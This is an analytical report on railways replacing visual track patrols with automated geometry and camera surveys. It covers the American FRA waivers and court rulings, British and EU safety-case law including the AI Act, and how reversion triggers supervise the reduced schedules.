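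To estimate how many injuries fewer patrols would prevent, a railroad needs the number of injuries per hour on the track, with separate figures for patrols, verification visits and repairs. A count of deaths cannot provide that estimate. The American waiver makes injury data optional, and CSX has declined to report the optional measures.

CSX's other figures give a rough idea of the change in exposure. Dropping one inspection a week on 4,516 miles of track removes about 19,400 miles of inspection a month. The 60 automated findings in April would have required 60 visits. Those visits would cancel out the benefit only if the average visit were as dangerous as about 320 miles of routine inspection.

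Some visits to check urgent findings may be more dangerous than a patrol. A patrol takes place on a known day, usually in a vehicle, so planners can arrange protection in advance. An inspector checking an urgent finding may have to go out on foot, at night, to a place where nobody expected to work. Slowing or stopping the trains first makes the visit less hurried. Software that raises fewer false alarms, such as Network Rail's clamp model, reduces the number of visits.

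The safety benefit also depends on how the railroad uses the time saved. If inspectors spend it on the closer inspections that Norfolk Southern described, they may be near trains for as long as before, and on foot for more of that time. The railroad could not then also count those hours as time away from danger.

Fewer patrols may also shift risk from inspectors to passengers and train crews. A monthly geometry survey cannot replace a patrol, because an inspector looking for loose bolts can also see that a flood has washed out the ballast or that something is blocking the line, and can have trains stopped at once.

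Owners can also make patrols safer, without reducing how often they happen, by closing the line while people are on it. This delays trains, so it is easiest on lines with quiet periods. Staffing also affects safety. After a train killed a track worker at Queens Village, New York, in 2017, the NTSB concluded that the lookout and the foreman were probably tired from overtime shifts. An owner that cuts patrols to protect its inspectors may lose much of the benefit if the remaining inspectors work 13-hour days.

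## Getting permission to replace required visual inspections

A railroad cannot cut its patrols where the law sets how many it must make. The American inspection requirements date from 1971, according to The Hill. Railroads could add automated surveys, but it took them seven years and three court rulings to get industry-wide permission to do fewer visual inspections.

Under American law, the Federal Railroad Administration can give permission in two ways. It can temporarily suspend a rule for a test programme if the suspension is necessary for the test, no broader than the test requires, and subject to conditions strict enough to assure safety. It can also grant a longer waiver if doing so is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety". Long Island Rail Road, a commuter line, has had such a waiver since 1974. It inspects track visually once a week instead of twice and runs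 a staffed geometry car every quarter. The freight railroads wanted something similar for unstaffed systems on a much larger network.

### BNSF's requests and the courts

BNSF went first, and its three requests show how the regulator's position changed.

| Request | Track | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018: test programme | 1,348 miles in Nebraska and Wyoming | Approved in autumn 2018 |
| July 2020: waiver | Whole network | January 2021: approved for the test territory and 4,635 miles between Chicago and Los Angeles |
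| June 2021: expansion | 4,717 more miles, mostly between Chicago and Seattle | Refused in March 2022 and June 2023; a court ordered approval in June 2024 |

The test had four phases. BNSF made fewer visual inspections in each one and had to meet stricter safety benchmarks before moving to the next. The track workers' union, BMWED, sued, arguing that the regulator had not shown that the test required a suspension or that it would be safe. The regulator replied that nobody can test a reduced schedule while the full one continues. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument in *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division/IBT v. Department of Transportation* (2019).

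Other large railroads then ran their own tests. CSX's, for example, covered about 1,818 miles in 13 subdivisions, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2020). But the agency acknowledged in its 2025 decision that several railroads never went below the legal minimum of visual inspections. By the agency's own argument in court, those tests could not show what happens when railroads do fewer visual inspections.

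The regulator refused BNSF's expansion in March 2022 because its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee was still trying to agree on a national approach. It also refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver that year, and by December 2025 had not ruled on that railroad's request for reconsideration. It then ended the remaining test programmes.

BNSF challenged the refusal in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. Smith (2023) wrote for the court in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration* that the regulator had "barely articulated any basis at all", and the court gave the regulator 100 days to decide again. The regulator refused again, this time giving three reasons: the committee should settle the matter, BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety, and its record so far did not justify one.

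In a second opinion in the same case, Smith (2024) rejected all three reasons. The committee's working group had met 11 times without reaching agreement, and the regulator had closed the task in March 2024, so there was nothing left to wait for. In rejecting the reason based on BNSF's record, the court relied on the regulator's 2021 letter, which promised "specific conditions, which if met, will allow BNSF to expand". The court's ruling on the remaining reason matters most to other applicants. It held that the statute requires a waiver to be consistent with safety, and that the regulator was wrong to demand an improvement in safety.

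The court did not establish that fewer visual inspections are safe. The regulator had listed conditions that automated surveys cannot detect directly, including poor drainage, bad ties and defective joint bars. The judges objected that the regulator had known about these limitations in 2021, had granted a waiver anyway, and never explained why it now saw them differently.

Judge Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but dissented from the order to approve the expansion. The 2021 letter also said that BNSF "may petition" to add territory, which Graves read as permission to ask. That seems a more natural reading than the majority's.

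In January 2025, Chiem (2025) reported in *Rail Group Rips FRA In 8th Circ. Waiver Battle* that the industry had accused the regulator, in another court, of deliberately delaying waiver decisions.

### What the industry asked for and what it got

The Association of American Railroads (AAR) filed its *TGMS Waiver Petition* (2025) on behalf of all its members on 24 April. The regulator took comments for 60 days and received 34. It declined two requests for a public hearing and issued its decision on 5 December.

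| | Existing rule | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week on busier track | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Longest interval between traversals of a main track | Two weeks | One month | Two weeks |
| Geometry surveys | None on ordinary freight track | Monthly | Monthly |
| Multiclass drop defect | Immediate remedy when an inspector finds it | Verify or start remedy within 48 hours of the survey | Protect as soon as a reviewer validates it |
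| Other geometry defect | Immediate remedy when an inspector finds it | Verify or start remedy within 72 hours of the survey | Protect within 24 hours of validation |
| Who may use it | | AAR members | Any railroad, including commuter lines |
| Term | | At least five years | Five years |

A traversal is a trip along the track itself. The rules let an inspector riding on one track also inspect the track beside it, so they separately limit how long a main track can go without anyone riding or walking along it.

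The remedy times are hard to compare directly because AAR proposed counting from the survey, while the regulator starts counting only after review. If the review is slow, the granted terms could allow more time than AAR proposed. The regulator also halved the maximum defect rates that AAR had proposed for staying in the scheme.

The first seven conditions set out how a railroad joins and what it must do:

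- *Notice.* At least 30 days before starting, the railroad must send the regulator a list of the subdivisions (named stretches of line) it will include, with their tonnage, track charts, technical details of the instruments and the previous month's inspection records. The waiver then takes effect on the date the railroad proposed, without a further approval.
- *Fixed territory.* The list cannot change for a year, so a railroad cannot drop a line because its results are poor.
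- *Training.* Before the start date, the railroad must train all the track inspectors, first-line supervisors and other affected staff on those lines. The training must cover the new inspection procedures, the instruments, verification and reporting. The regulator set no minimum hours and no test.
- *Equipment.* The instruments must meet the federal design standard for geometry systems on high-speed track. AAR had asked for exceptions for some light road-rail vehicles and for instruments up to five feet from a heavily loaded axle. Condition 5 contains neither. The railroad must also hand over technical and maintenance records on request.
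- *Inspections.* Instruments must survey all main tracks and sidings on the listed lines at least monthly, and an inspector must still examine them weekly.

The waiver expires on 5 December 2030. A railroad association seeking an extension must apply at least six months earlier and demonstrate compliance.

### Which arguments the regulator accepted

AAR claimed that the waiver would help railroads detect defects earlier, reduce injuries and operate more efficiently, including by making better use of inspectors. The regulator granted the waiver but wrote that it "needs data to confirm these specific conclusions" and invited railroads to collect the data voluntarily.

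AAR argues that instruments detect small changes in track geometry before a person would, so railroads repair them sooner and the track improves. Its main evidence is that instruments found 3.08 defects per 100 miles on the test lines before the programmes began and 0.24 over the life of the programmes. Repeated surveys followed by repairs would lower that rate however often people inspected the track. The figures therefore support more surveys, which railroads can run without a waiver, but they do not show that railroads can safely do fewer visual inspections. A railroad that saves money on patrols may, however, have more reason to pay for surveys. In 2023 the regulator concluded only that the tests showed "potential safety benefits".

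Spending less time on the track could reduce injuries to inspectors because they would be less exposed to trains, but AAR's petition contained no injury rates for visual inspection. The regulator will count this benefit only if a railroad can link fewer inspections to fewer injuries among inspectors, and a drop in injuries to train crews would not be enough.

AAR argued that railroads could make better use of inspectors by sending them to places the data identified as weak. The regulator also left measurement of the wider efficiency claim voluntary, and suggested total track time for maintenance as one possible measure. That could show whether trains lost less time to maintenance, but not whether inspectors used the hours they saved to inspect the weak places.

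Opponents had more success. Twelve senators, in the letter from Senator Gillibrand's office, pointed out that inspectors look for 17 kinds of safety problem besides track geometry, such as missing spikes and obstructions. AAR answered that conditions the instruments miss develop slowly, so two visual inspections a month would catch them. Ties often do rot slowly, but a washout or a snapped joint bar happens suddenly.

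A simple calculation shows what the different schedules mean. Suppose an inspector has a 65 per cent chance of finding a defect on each visit, the average in the Purdue bridge trial, and the visits are independent and evenly spaced. On average, a defect that only an inspector can find would stay in the track for this long:

| Schedule | Average time before an inspector finds it |
|---|---|
| Twice a week | 4 days |
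| Once a week | 7 days |
| Twice a month | 16 days |

The regulator partly accepted this objection, refusing the twice-monthly schedule and keeping the limit on traversals. It chose weekly inspections because that was the most common frequency in the test programmes. This is a practical reason to study weekly inspections further, but it does not show that they are frequent enough to catch defects other than geometry defects.

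The regulator fully accepted the objection to slower repairs, since nobody had justified longer deadlines than BNSF was already meeting.

The regulator also largely conceded that the trial evidence was weak. It wrote that railroads should widely demonstrate weekly inspections "before further reductions are considered", and that data from a railroad that doesn't reduce inspections cannot show that reductions are safe. AAR had claimed that tests with less than one visual inspection a week "demonstrated that safety is not compromised".

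Derailments are too rare for a small test to prove that. Suppose a test line normally has one track-caused derailment a year, and fewer inspections double the rate. Four or more derailments in a year would be reasonable evidence of an increase, since that would happen in fewer than one year in 20 at the old rate. But even at the doubled rate, it would happen in only about one year in seven, so a year with few derailments would prove very little.

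A larger trial is a sensible response to this problem, and the regulator's decision is easier to defend as a trial than as a finding that the new schedule is equally safe. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presents it as expanded field testing. But the announcement also says there will be "only minor changes" to inspections by people, which understates the change, since the waiver allows these inspections to be halved on busy freight lines.

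### The roll-out in 2026

BMWED has published the dates and mileages from the railroads' notices. The Norfolk Southern date comes from the union through the Altoona Mirror.

| Railroad | Start in 2026 | Track covered |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | 29 March | 2,198 miles |
| BNSF | South: 5 April; north: planned for 5 July | 23,933 miles in total |
| CSX | 1 July | 4,516 miles in 40 subdivisions |
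| Norfolk Southern | 2 August | Includes the line through Altoona, Pennsylvania |

The first three notices cover about 30,600 miles of track, more than three-quarters of it BNSF's. The union says it has confirmation that Union Pacific and BNSF cut visual inspections to once a week on track where the waiver had taken effect by spring.

Four trains derailed just west of Altoona in 2026, two of them after 2 August, the Altoona Mirror reported. Norfolk Southern says it kept up its visual inspections there. If it did, a reduced schedule cannot have caused the derailments, and the line's safety record is not evidence that a reduced schedule is safe. The railroad's monthly inspection records should show which schedule it followed.

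BMWED also complained about the first two notices, saying that neither Union Pacific nor BNSF had submitted the full geometry measurements and that Union Pacific's records did not show complete coverage of any reporting group in the month before its notice. The waiver requires "all TGMS inspection records" for that month, which could mean either the raw measurements or only the reports made from them. The waiver does not require complete survey coverage before it starts, so incomplete coverage would weaken the baseline but would not clearly breach the waiver.

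The union's complaint about timing is more persuasive. Because of a posting problem, BNSF's track charts were not on the public docket before the southern lines switched to the new schedule. CSX then marked its own charts and timetables as proprietary, according to BMWED. The 30-day notice gives outsiders their only chance to examine a railroad's plan before the railroad reduces inspections, and it is of little use to them if they don't know which track the plan covers.

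The regulator plans to decide after the first year whether to consider further reductions. Union Pacific, the first to start, will not have a full year of results until the end of March 2027, and the other railroads will reach that point later.

### The Titus amendment

Congress may end the experiment early. In May 2026 the House transportation committee added the Secure Tracks Act to the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport funding bill. Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, proposed the amendment, which passed 35 to 31, according to the Association of Metropolitan Planning Organizations (AMPO, 2026). Democrats hold 31 of the committee's 67 seats, so at least four Republicans must have supported it.

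*Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (2026) would require visual inspection twice a week on main lines of Class 3 or above. The existing waiver lifts a regulation and could not excuse railroads from a statute, so they would presumably have to restore the second weekly inspection on those lines.

The amendment would also bar any safety waiver for an alternative inspection method that "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" recognised in federal rules. No existing technology detects them all, and neither does visual inspection. Read literally, the clause would block even a trial in which people kept looking for everything the machine missed. A narrower clause could require the applicant to show that its methods together check for every defect type often enough.

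The amendment would make automated surveys compulsory on many lines, including those of railroads that have not joined the waiver. But on heavily used Class 4 track it would require only four geometry surveys a year, compared with 12 under the waiver. A railroad that did only the minimum would do one more visual inspection each week than under the waiver, but eight fewer geometry surveys a year.

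The committee approved the whole bill by 62 votes to 2 (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). In June, House leaders had not yet scheduled a floor vote, according to AMPO's *The BUILD America 250 Act Legislative Guide* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted on 27 May that the responsible Senate committees had not released their text. The funding law the bill would replace was due to expire on 30 September. On 30 October, the Altoona Mirror still described the waiver as available to Norfolk Southern. The Senate could drop or rewrite the clause, so the status of H.R. 8870, the House bill, is worth checking before planning around the amendment.

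### Steps an applicant elsewhere could reuse

The American case suggests the following order of work for a duty holder that wants to depart from a fixed inspection rule.

1. Identify exactly which duty needs relief and what legal test applies. If the law already allows extra surveys, start them now and use the results as a baseline.
2. List every defect that the present inspection can find. For each one, name the method that will find it under the new schedule and estimate how long it could go unnoticed.
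3. Test the reduced schedule itself on some lines, and keep similar lines on the old schedule for comparison. Choose the lines by lot where possible, because a railroad that picks its best track for the test will get flattering results.
4. Measure more than derailments. Independent inspectors can search both groups of lines for loose fastenings, bad ties and other defects that the instruments miss, which will reveal a problem much sooner than accidents will.
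5. Agree in writing what results would justify expansion, and whether meeting them guarantees approval or only allows another application. BNSF and its regulator spent more than two years in court partly over that distinction.
6. Publish the baseline and the affected locations before inspections fall. The regulator should confirm that the notice is complete before the start date, a step missing from the American waiver.
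7. Keep enough qualified inspectors to resume the old schedule. A waiver can expire, and a legislature can overrule it. A railroad that has already dismissed its inspectors may take a year or more to train replacements.

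## Showing that risk is controlled under British and European law

British law does not fix how often a railway must patrol its track, so a railway can replace patrols with cameras without a waiver if it shows that the risk stays acceptable. The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 (ROGS) require it to have a *safety management system*, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and checks through which it controls risk. When the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, sought help with a digital safety strategy, it wrote in its *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025) that railways must manage the risks of digital systems like any other risk.

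Railways in the European Union and Britain follow the Common Safety Method for risk assessment, set out in Regulation 402/2013, when they make significant changes. In a white paper for Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, Walter and Hegemann describe how Deutsche Bahn applied this method to its train-inspection software. Most of the difficulties they met would also arise in track inspection.

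### Defining the change and judging its significance

Suppose a railway patrols a line on foot every week and wants to replace every second patrol with a camera-train survey. A machine-learning model will search the images for broken fastenings and cracked joint bars, and a reviewer will check whatever it flags.

The railway first defines the system, including its purpose, parts, boundaries and surroundings. The definition should cover the reviewer, the person who can stop trains, and the patrols that remain. If the railway leaves out the patrols, nobody will assess what happens to the defects that only a patrol can find.

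The surroundings of a learned model are hard to define because its performance can depend on small differences in the pictures. Walter and Hegemann borrow a concept from self-driving cars, the *operational design domain*, which lists the conditions in which a system should work. Even five conditions (light, weather, train speed, type of fastening and dirt on the track) with four values each give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Sixteen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once. These tests are a sensible start because studies of ordinary software have traced many failures to one condition or a combination of two. But a learned model can also fail because of something missing from the list, such as a new colour of paint.

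Next, the railway judges whether the change is significant. The regulation lists six criteria.

| Criterion | The camera survey |
|---|---|
| Worst credible result of a failure | A derailment |
| Novelty | High, if the railway has never relied on a learned model |
| Complexity | High, because cameras, software, reviewers and patrols depend on one another |
| Ability to monitor the change | Limited, because missed defects stay hidden |
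| Ability to reverse it | Good, while the railway still employs enough patrol staff |
| Earlier changes judged not significant | The railway must consider them together with this one |

This change looks significant. But the railway makes that judgement itself, and if it decides a change is not significant, it can skip the rest of the method, including the independent assessment. It must still record its reasons. The last criterion matters for learned models because a supplier may retrain one every few months. Each retraining may change the model only slightly, but after two years it could behave quite differently from the one the railway assessed.

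### Hazards, requirements and data

The railway then records every reasonably foreseeable hazard in a hazard log. For ordinary equipment, engineers can go through the parts and consider how each might break. A learned model can miss a cracked joint bar with nothing broken, so the log has to cover the data and the people as well. Deutsche Bahn's log groups its AI hazards under headings such as dataset quality, labelling, image coverage and "information overflow", and the engineers derived safety requirements from each group. For the camera survey, some of the entries might look like this:

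| Hazard | Safety requirement | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses damage to a rare type of fastening | A minimum detection rate for each type | Supplier and railway |
| Pictures are too blurred to use | The software reports the stretch as not surveyed, and a patrol goes out | Railway |
| Alerts arrive faster than reviewers can check them | A limit on alerts per shift, with a speed restriction for any excess | Railway |
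| A software update lowers the detection rate | No update without a repeat of the acceptance test | Supplier |

The supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret, but the railway cannot properly assess the first hazard without knowing which fastenings the data include.

Walter and Hegemann want qualified maintenance staff to label the pictures, using a written guide that gives them the option of answering "uncertain". They also suggest checking whether the labellers agree, with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

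κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pictures on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each labeller marks 5 per cent of the pictures as damaged and they agree on 92 per cent of all pictures. Because damage is rare, they would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. Of the pictures that one labeller calls damaged, the other calls only one in five damaged, so a model trained on those labels would have little to learn from.

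Real pictures of damage are scarce, so Deutsche Bahn's engineers consider artificial ones essential for checking their software. They can generate images with another model, edit photographs, or damage parts deliberately. Walter and Hegemann warn against using the same technique for both training and test pictures, because the software may learn to recognise the technique instead of the damage.

### Three ways to accept the risk

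For each hazard that is not negligible, the railway must use at least one of the method's three ways of showing that the risk is acceptable.

Deutsche Bahn found a suitable code of practice for the ordinary software around the model. The European standard EN 50716 covers software for signalling and for equipment on trains. An inspection robot is neither, but the company's safety department considered it comparable to a sensor that checks the train at fixed intervals. The standard's requirements depend on the *safety integrity level*, a grade for how reliably a safety function must work. The supplier must meet every mandatory requirement for the level and justify omitting any highly recommended one. For the model itself, a research institute reviewed rulebooks from the rail, car, aviation and medical industries and found none that covered everything. Many were still being drafted in 2024,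 so a new applicant should repeat the search.

*A similar system.* Walter and Hegemann knew of no comparable system that had been replacing people in train inspection for long. A British track owner can cite Network Rail's pattern-recognition trains, which already replace manual inspections on some plain line. But a comparison with these trains holds only for similar functions and operating conditions. It would support a survey for missing fasteners on the same kind of track much better than one for cracked joint bars, since Network Rail excludes jointed track from its system.

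That left Deutsche Bahn with explicit risk estimation. Its engineers laid out the argument as a tree in *goal structuring notation*. They divided the top claim, for example that the model is safe to use in a depot, into smaller claims until each was specific enough to support with a test result or document. The tree makes gaps easy to find, but a complete tree can still rest on poor tests. The company had not published its full trees when the white paper appeared, so other railways could not copy or criticise them.

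### Comparing the camera with the patrol

A European railway standard contains the principle that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces. To apply it, Walter and Hegemann propose a *shadow experiment*, in which the machine and a worker inspect the same things over the same period while the worker's inspection still counts.

They leave open how to score the result. If the camera misses two broken fastenings that the patrol finds, but finds five cracked joint bars that the patrol misses, it is not obvious which did better. One option they mention is to let a success offset a failure only if both concern functions with the same safety integrity level. They also point out that little is known about how often people miss defects in railway maintenance.

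That gap can change the answer. Suppose the camera finds 90 per cent of the defects that can appear in its pictures and none of the others, such as loose bolts. Assume also that inspections are independent and defects start at random times. The table shows how long a defect goes undetected on average, for two guesses about how good patrols are.

| | Patrols find 65% | Patrols find 85% |
|---|---|---|
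| Patrol every week, any defect | 7.3 days | 4.7 days |
| Patrol and camera alternating, defects the camera can find | 5.4 days | 4.5 days |
| Patrol and camera alternating, other defects | 14.5 days | 9.5 days |
| Largest share of "other" defects for which the new schedule is no slower overall | 21% | 5% |

If patrols find 65 per cent of defects, the new schedule is at least as quick overall as long as no more than about a fifth of defects are invisible to the camera, but if patrols find 85 per cent, that limit falls to about a twentieth. A railway that wrongly assumes its inspectors are poor can therefore justify a change that makes the line less safe. Before the change, the railway should measure what share of defects its own patrols find, using planted defects or an independent search.

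An average also treats all defects as equally dangerous. If the defects the camera cannot find are more likely to derail a train, the railway should give them more weight, which lowers the limits in the last row.

### Independent assessment

Finally, the railway shows that it has met its safety requirements. An independent assessment body examines how the railway applied the method and whether the results are sound. The body writes a report, but the railway remains responsible for the decision and must declare that it has controlled the identified hazards.

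An assessor used to signalling may not know how to spot test pictures that have ended up in the training data. The railway should therefore check that the assessment body has people who understand machine learning, and the railway's contract with the supplier should give them access to the data.

AI may also start to affect the assessment itself. Under its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), the Office of Rail and Road will look at how applicants use AI to produce evidence of compliance with technical standards and how assessment bodies use it to evaluate that evidence. This work concerns the authorisation of new trains and infrastructure, but applicants and assessors could use AI in the same way for changes to inspection. If both use similar models, the assessor may miss the applicant's mistakes, so a person should trace the most important claims back to the original test results.

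### The British regulator's plan

ORR published the plan on 29 May 2026, after three government ministers asked it in January to explain how it would enable safe innovation with AI. ORR will apply existing safety law and says its role is "not to regulate AI itself". It expects the use of AI in regulated activities to be "transparent, governable, auditable" and consistent with legal duties.

The plan does not define those three words. For the camera survey, they could reasonably mean that the railway can explain how a finding got its priority, that a named person can overrule or switch off the software, and that an outsider can reconstruct past decisions from the records. A railway could meet all three conditions with a model that misses a third of broken fastenings, so evidence that the model detects defects reliably has to come from applying the Common Safety Method.

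Two of the plan's six actions concern this evidence directly.

| Document | Due | Expected content |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Safety Strategy, with a chapter on the main risks | End of September 2026 | How railways should manage digital risks, including those of AI, throughout a system's life |
| Updated guidance on ROGS and the Common Safety Method | End of December 2026 | How existing legal duties apply to digital technology, including AI |

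The Office of Rail and Road's *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026) repeated the September date, but ORR's list of press releases did not include the strategy in early October. The regulator may have published it without an announcement, so a railway preparing a safety case should check with ORR for both documents.

The Office of Rail and Road has said the strategy will call for more cooperation between manufacturers and railways, which the railway in the example needs in order to learn about its supplier's data. The regulator also asked bidders to cover strong assurance for AI, in both safety-critical and other uses, and more attention to digital risk from senior managers, so the strategy will probably cover these too. Neither description of the strategy includes a minimum detection rate.

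The tender gives a good reason to examine more than the model. In 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian line in Wales while temporary speed restrictions were not showing as active. Railways often use these restrictions to slow trains over a defect awaiting repair. If the model finds the defect but the next system loses the restriction, trains may still cross the defect at normal speed.

The guidance may help mainly by telling railways which standards and guidance already exist. A review of ROGS found that few people in the industry knew about them. The Office of Rail and Road says that RSSB, the industry's safety body, has researched assurance, human factors and how AI fits into safety management systems. That range suits inspection, because a safety case needs evidence about the model, the surrounding software, the data and the people who use the system.

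The industry has its own AI action plan, led by GBRX, the strategic technology body for Britain's railway. According to Network Rail's *Railway sets course for AI on journey to Great British Railways* (2026), the plan aims to remove barriers around data, governance and skills and to move beyond isolated pilots. Like ORR, GBRX sees no need for wholly new methods of assurance. ORR lists infrastructure asset management among the plan's priority projects, but the three projects in the launch announcement concern fares, journey guidance and recovery from disruption.

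The announcement's closest example to inspection is outside the plan. South Eastern Railway has tried train-mounted cameras for finding infrastructure faults and is fitting them to 32 trains. Network Rail says that, in early results, the cameras identified 41 overheating incidents and helped prevent more than 9,000 minutes of delay. It does not report missed faults or false alarms, which would matter much more if the railway wanted the cameras to reduce inspections rather than add to them.

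ORR will also report by the end of March 2027 on whether regulatory sandboxes (time-limited trials with safeguards and oversight) could help. A sandbox would suit the camera survey if it measured the performance of both the patrols and the camera.

### Inspection software under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including duties on data, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. It does not bind railways in Great Britain, but it applies to a British supplier that sells software in the EU.

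The European Commission explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. For infrastructure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Road bridges and gas pipelines can therefore fall within it, but railways are not on the list.

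Whether a ranking tool counts as a safety component is less clear. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they are the main guide to how authorities will read the Act. The European Commission gives these examples for infrastructure:

| System | Safety function? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance of infrastructure | No | It is one precaution among several, and operation stays safe without it |
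| Robots that patrol heating plants | No | They only detect problems and cannot intervene |
| Recognition of heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | It helps prevent a collapse, and a failure could put people on the bridge at risk |

The last two examples are hard to reconcile because both systems only detect a problem. The difference may be that a heavy lorry on a weak bridge is an immediate danger, while the plant has other protection. If so, software that ranks potholes for next year's repairs is not a safety component, but software that warns of a bridge about to fail probably is.

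The predictive-maintenance example assumes that other safeguards remain. If a road authority halves its bridge inspections because the software ranks most bridges as sound, the software is no longer just one precaution among several, and the authority would have a weak case for relying on the example. The Commission should address this in the final guidelines, which are due by the end of 2026, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy.

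A supplier's marketing can also affect the classification. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that classification under the draft takes into account the use the supplier intends, including as described in its sales material. A contract clause that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the supplier promotes those uses elsewhere. A brochure that advertises a tool as a replacement for bridge inspections could therefore undermine a claim that the tool only assists with maintenance planning. Having a person check the results does not remove a system from the high-risk class either.

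Software that assigns work to inspectors may also be high-risk because Annex III covers employment. According to ADVANT Nctm, this category includes systems that assign tasks or monitor performance, particularly those that use data about people's behaviour. Ranking track segments should not qualify, but using past performance to choose which inspector gets which segment might, even on a railway.

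Rail is also treated differently under the product route, because the Act as adopted in 2024 lists the EU's railway interoperability directive in section B of Annex I. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the Commission must take the duties into account when it writes new rules under the directive. Software that sorts track photographs in an office may not be a product under the directive at all. In either case, the railway must still follow the Common Safety Method if the change is significant. Walter and Hegemann reported in 2024 that nobody had finally settled whether their train-inspection system was high-risk, but they included the high-risk requirements in their hazard log anyway. Doing the same for track would be prudent, since meeting most of the requirements produces useful evidence even if they don't legally apply.

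The dates have changed. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from another law firm, gives the new dates for the high-risk duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including road traffic and gas supply | 2 December 2027 |
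| Products under section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Neither date applies to railway products under section B. Systems already on the market have a grace period, but a significant change in design can end it. An owner that regularly retrains a model should ask its supplier whether the new version would count as a significant change.

### Goals without numbers

Critics of goal-based law usually object that it lets weak evidence pass. The railway judges whether its own change is significant, writes the hazard log and chooses how to show that the risk is acceptable. The method sets no minimum sensitivity for an inspection. Network Rail's clamp filter, for example, went into use without a public figure for how many real faults it discards. The Office of Rail and Road's annual health and safety report for 2025–26 found that the industry's management of risk was not yet providing the control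 and assurance required.

Since 2015 the Common Safety Method has included a numerical target of one failure in a billion operating hours for technical failures that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths. But a missed crack usually causes an accident only if later inspections miss it too, so the target does not obviously apply to inspection software. No trial could confirm that the software met the target either, because by the rule of three that would take about three billion hours without a failure.

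Defenders of goal-based regulation reply that fixed rules preserve old methods, and the long American dispute over waivers supports their view. Fixed rules also do not guarantee good evidence. A requirement to inspect twice a week, for example, sets the number of visits but does not measure the share of defects that inspectors find.

Both sides have a point, and a regulator can satisfy both by leaving the method to the railway while requiring numbers in the safety case. Britain has made some progress in this direction on cost. The Office of Rail and Road's *ORR welcomes industry progress on improving cost effective rail safety decisions* (2025) reports that Network Rail has introduced a tool for weighing the costs and benefits of safety decisions, after the regulator asked for a more consistent, evidence-based approach. But using such a tool requires an estimate of how many defects each option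 would miss. ORR could use its updated guidance to ask for that estimate, with its margin of error, for each type of defect and for both the camera and the patrol it would replace.

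## Supervising the system once it is in use

A safety case or waiver application describes an inspection system before anyone has relied on it for long. Track ages, suppliers update software and managers cut budgets, so the regulator also needs a way to notice when the new schedule stops working. The American track waiver has two numerical limits that automatically restore the old schedule. The regulator also receives monthly reports and can suspend the waiver at its discretion.

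### The two limits and their margin

Condition 9 of the waiver allows automated surveys to find at most 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 multiclass drop defects per 100 miles tested. The railroad calculates both rates by the Saturday after a survey. If either exceeds its limit, the railroad must return to the old inspection schedule on Sunday and stay on it until both rates are back within the limits. Such a threshold is called a *reversion trigger*. The railroads' trade association had proposed reverting only after two consecutive months over a limit, but the Federal Railroad Administration thought this did too little to address the risk of derailment.

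The count covers gauge, profile, alignment, cross-level and warp, as well as curves whose shape is unsafe at the permitted speed. A condition counts if it would be legal only at the speeds allowed for a lower track class.

CSX's surveys in April 2026 found 60 geometry defects, or 0.22 per 100 miles. The railroad could have found 534 that month, about nine times this baseline, and still have qualified for fewer visual inspections. It found one multiclass drop defect, and the limit allowed 26.

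Some margin is sensible because defect rates vary by chance, and inspectors shouldn't have to change schedules every few weeks. But if CSX normally finds 60 defects a month, chance alone would rarely raise the count above 85.

The regulator took the limits from BNSF's earlier waiver. In its request to extend that waiver, BNSF reported "substantial improvements" in defect rates, according to the Federal Register (2025). The industry's figures show that defects on its test lines fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles. A line that had improved that much could lose about 60 per cent of the improvement before reaching 2.0 defects per 100 miles.

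A second limit based on each railroad's own baseline would be reached sooner. If it were set at twice the baseline, CSX would revert at about 120 defects a month. Used alone, this limit would allow more defects on railroads that start with worse track, so the fixed limit should stay as well.

### One bad line in a group of 40

The limits apply to the average for a group of subdivisions, and each railroad proposes its own groups. CSX put all 40 of its subdivisions into one. Suppose 39 of them have the April rate, one has 20 defects per 100 miles, and all get the same survey mileage. The group's average is then

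(39 × 0.22 + 20) ÷ 40 = 0.72

This is well within the limit, although each survey of the bad subdivision would find about 23 defects if the subdivision were of average length. The table shows the result for smaller groups.

| Subdivisions in the group | Average with one at 20 per 100 miles | Old schedule returns? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.72 | No |
| 20 | 1.2 | No |
| 8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 5.2 | Yes |

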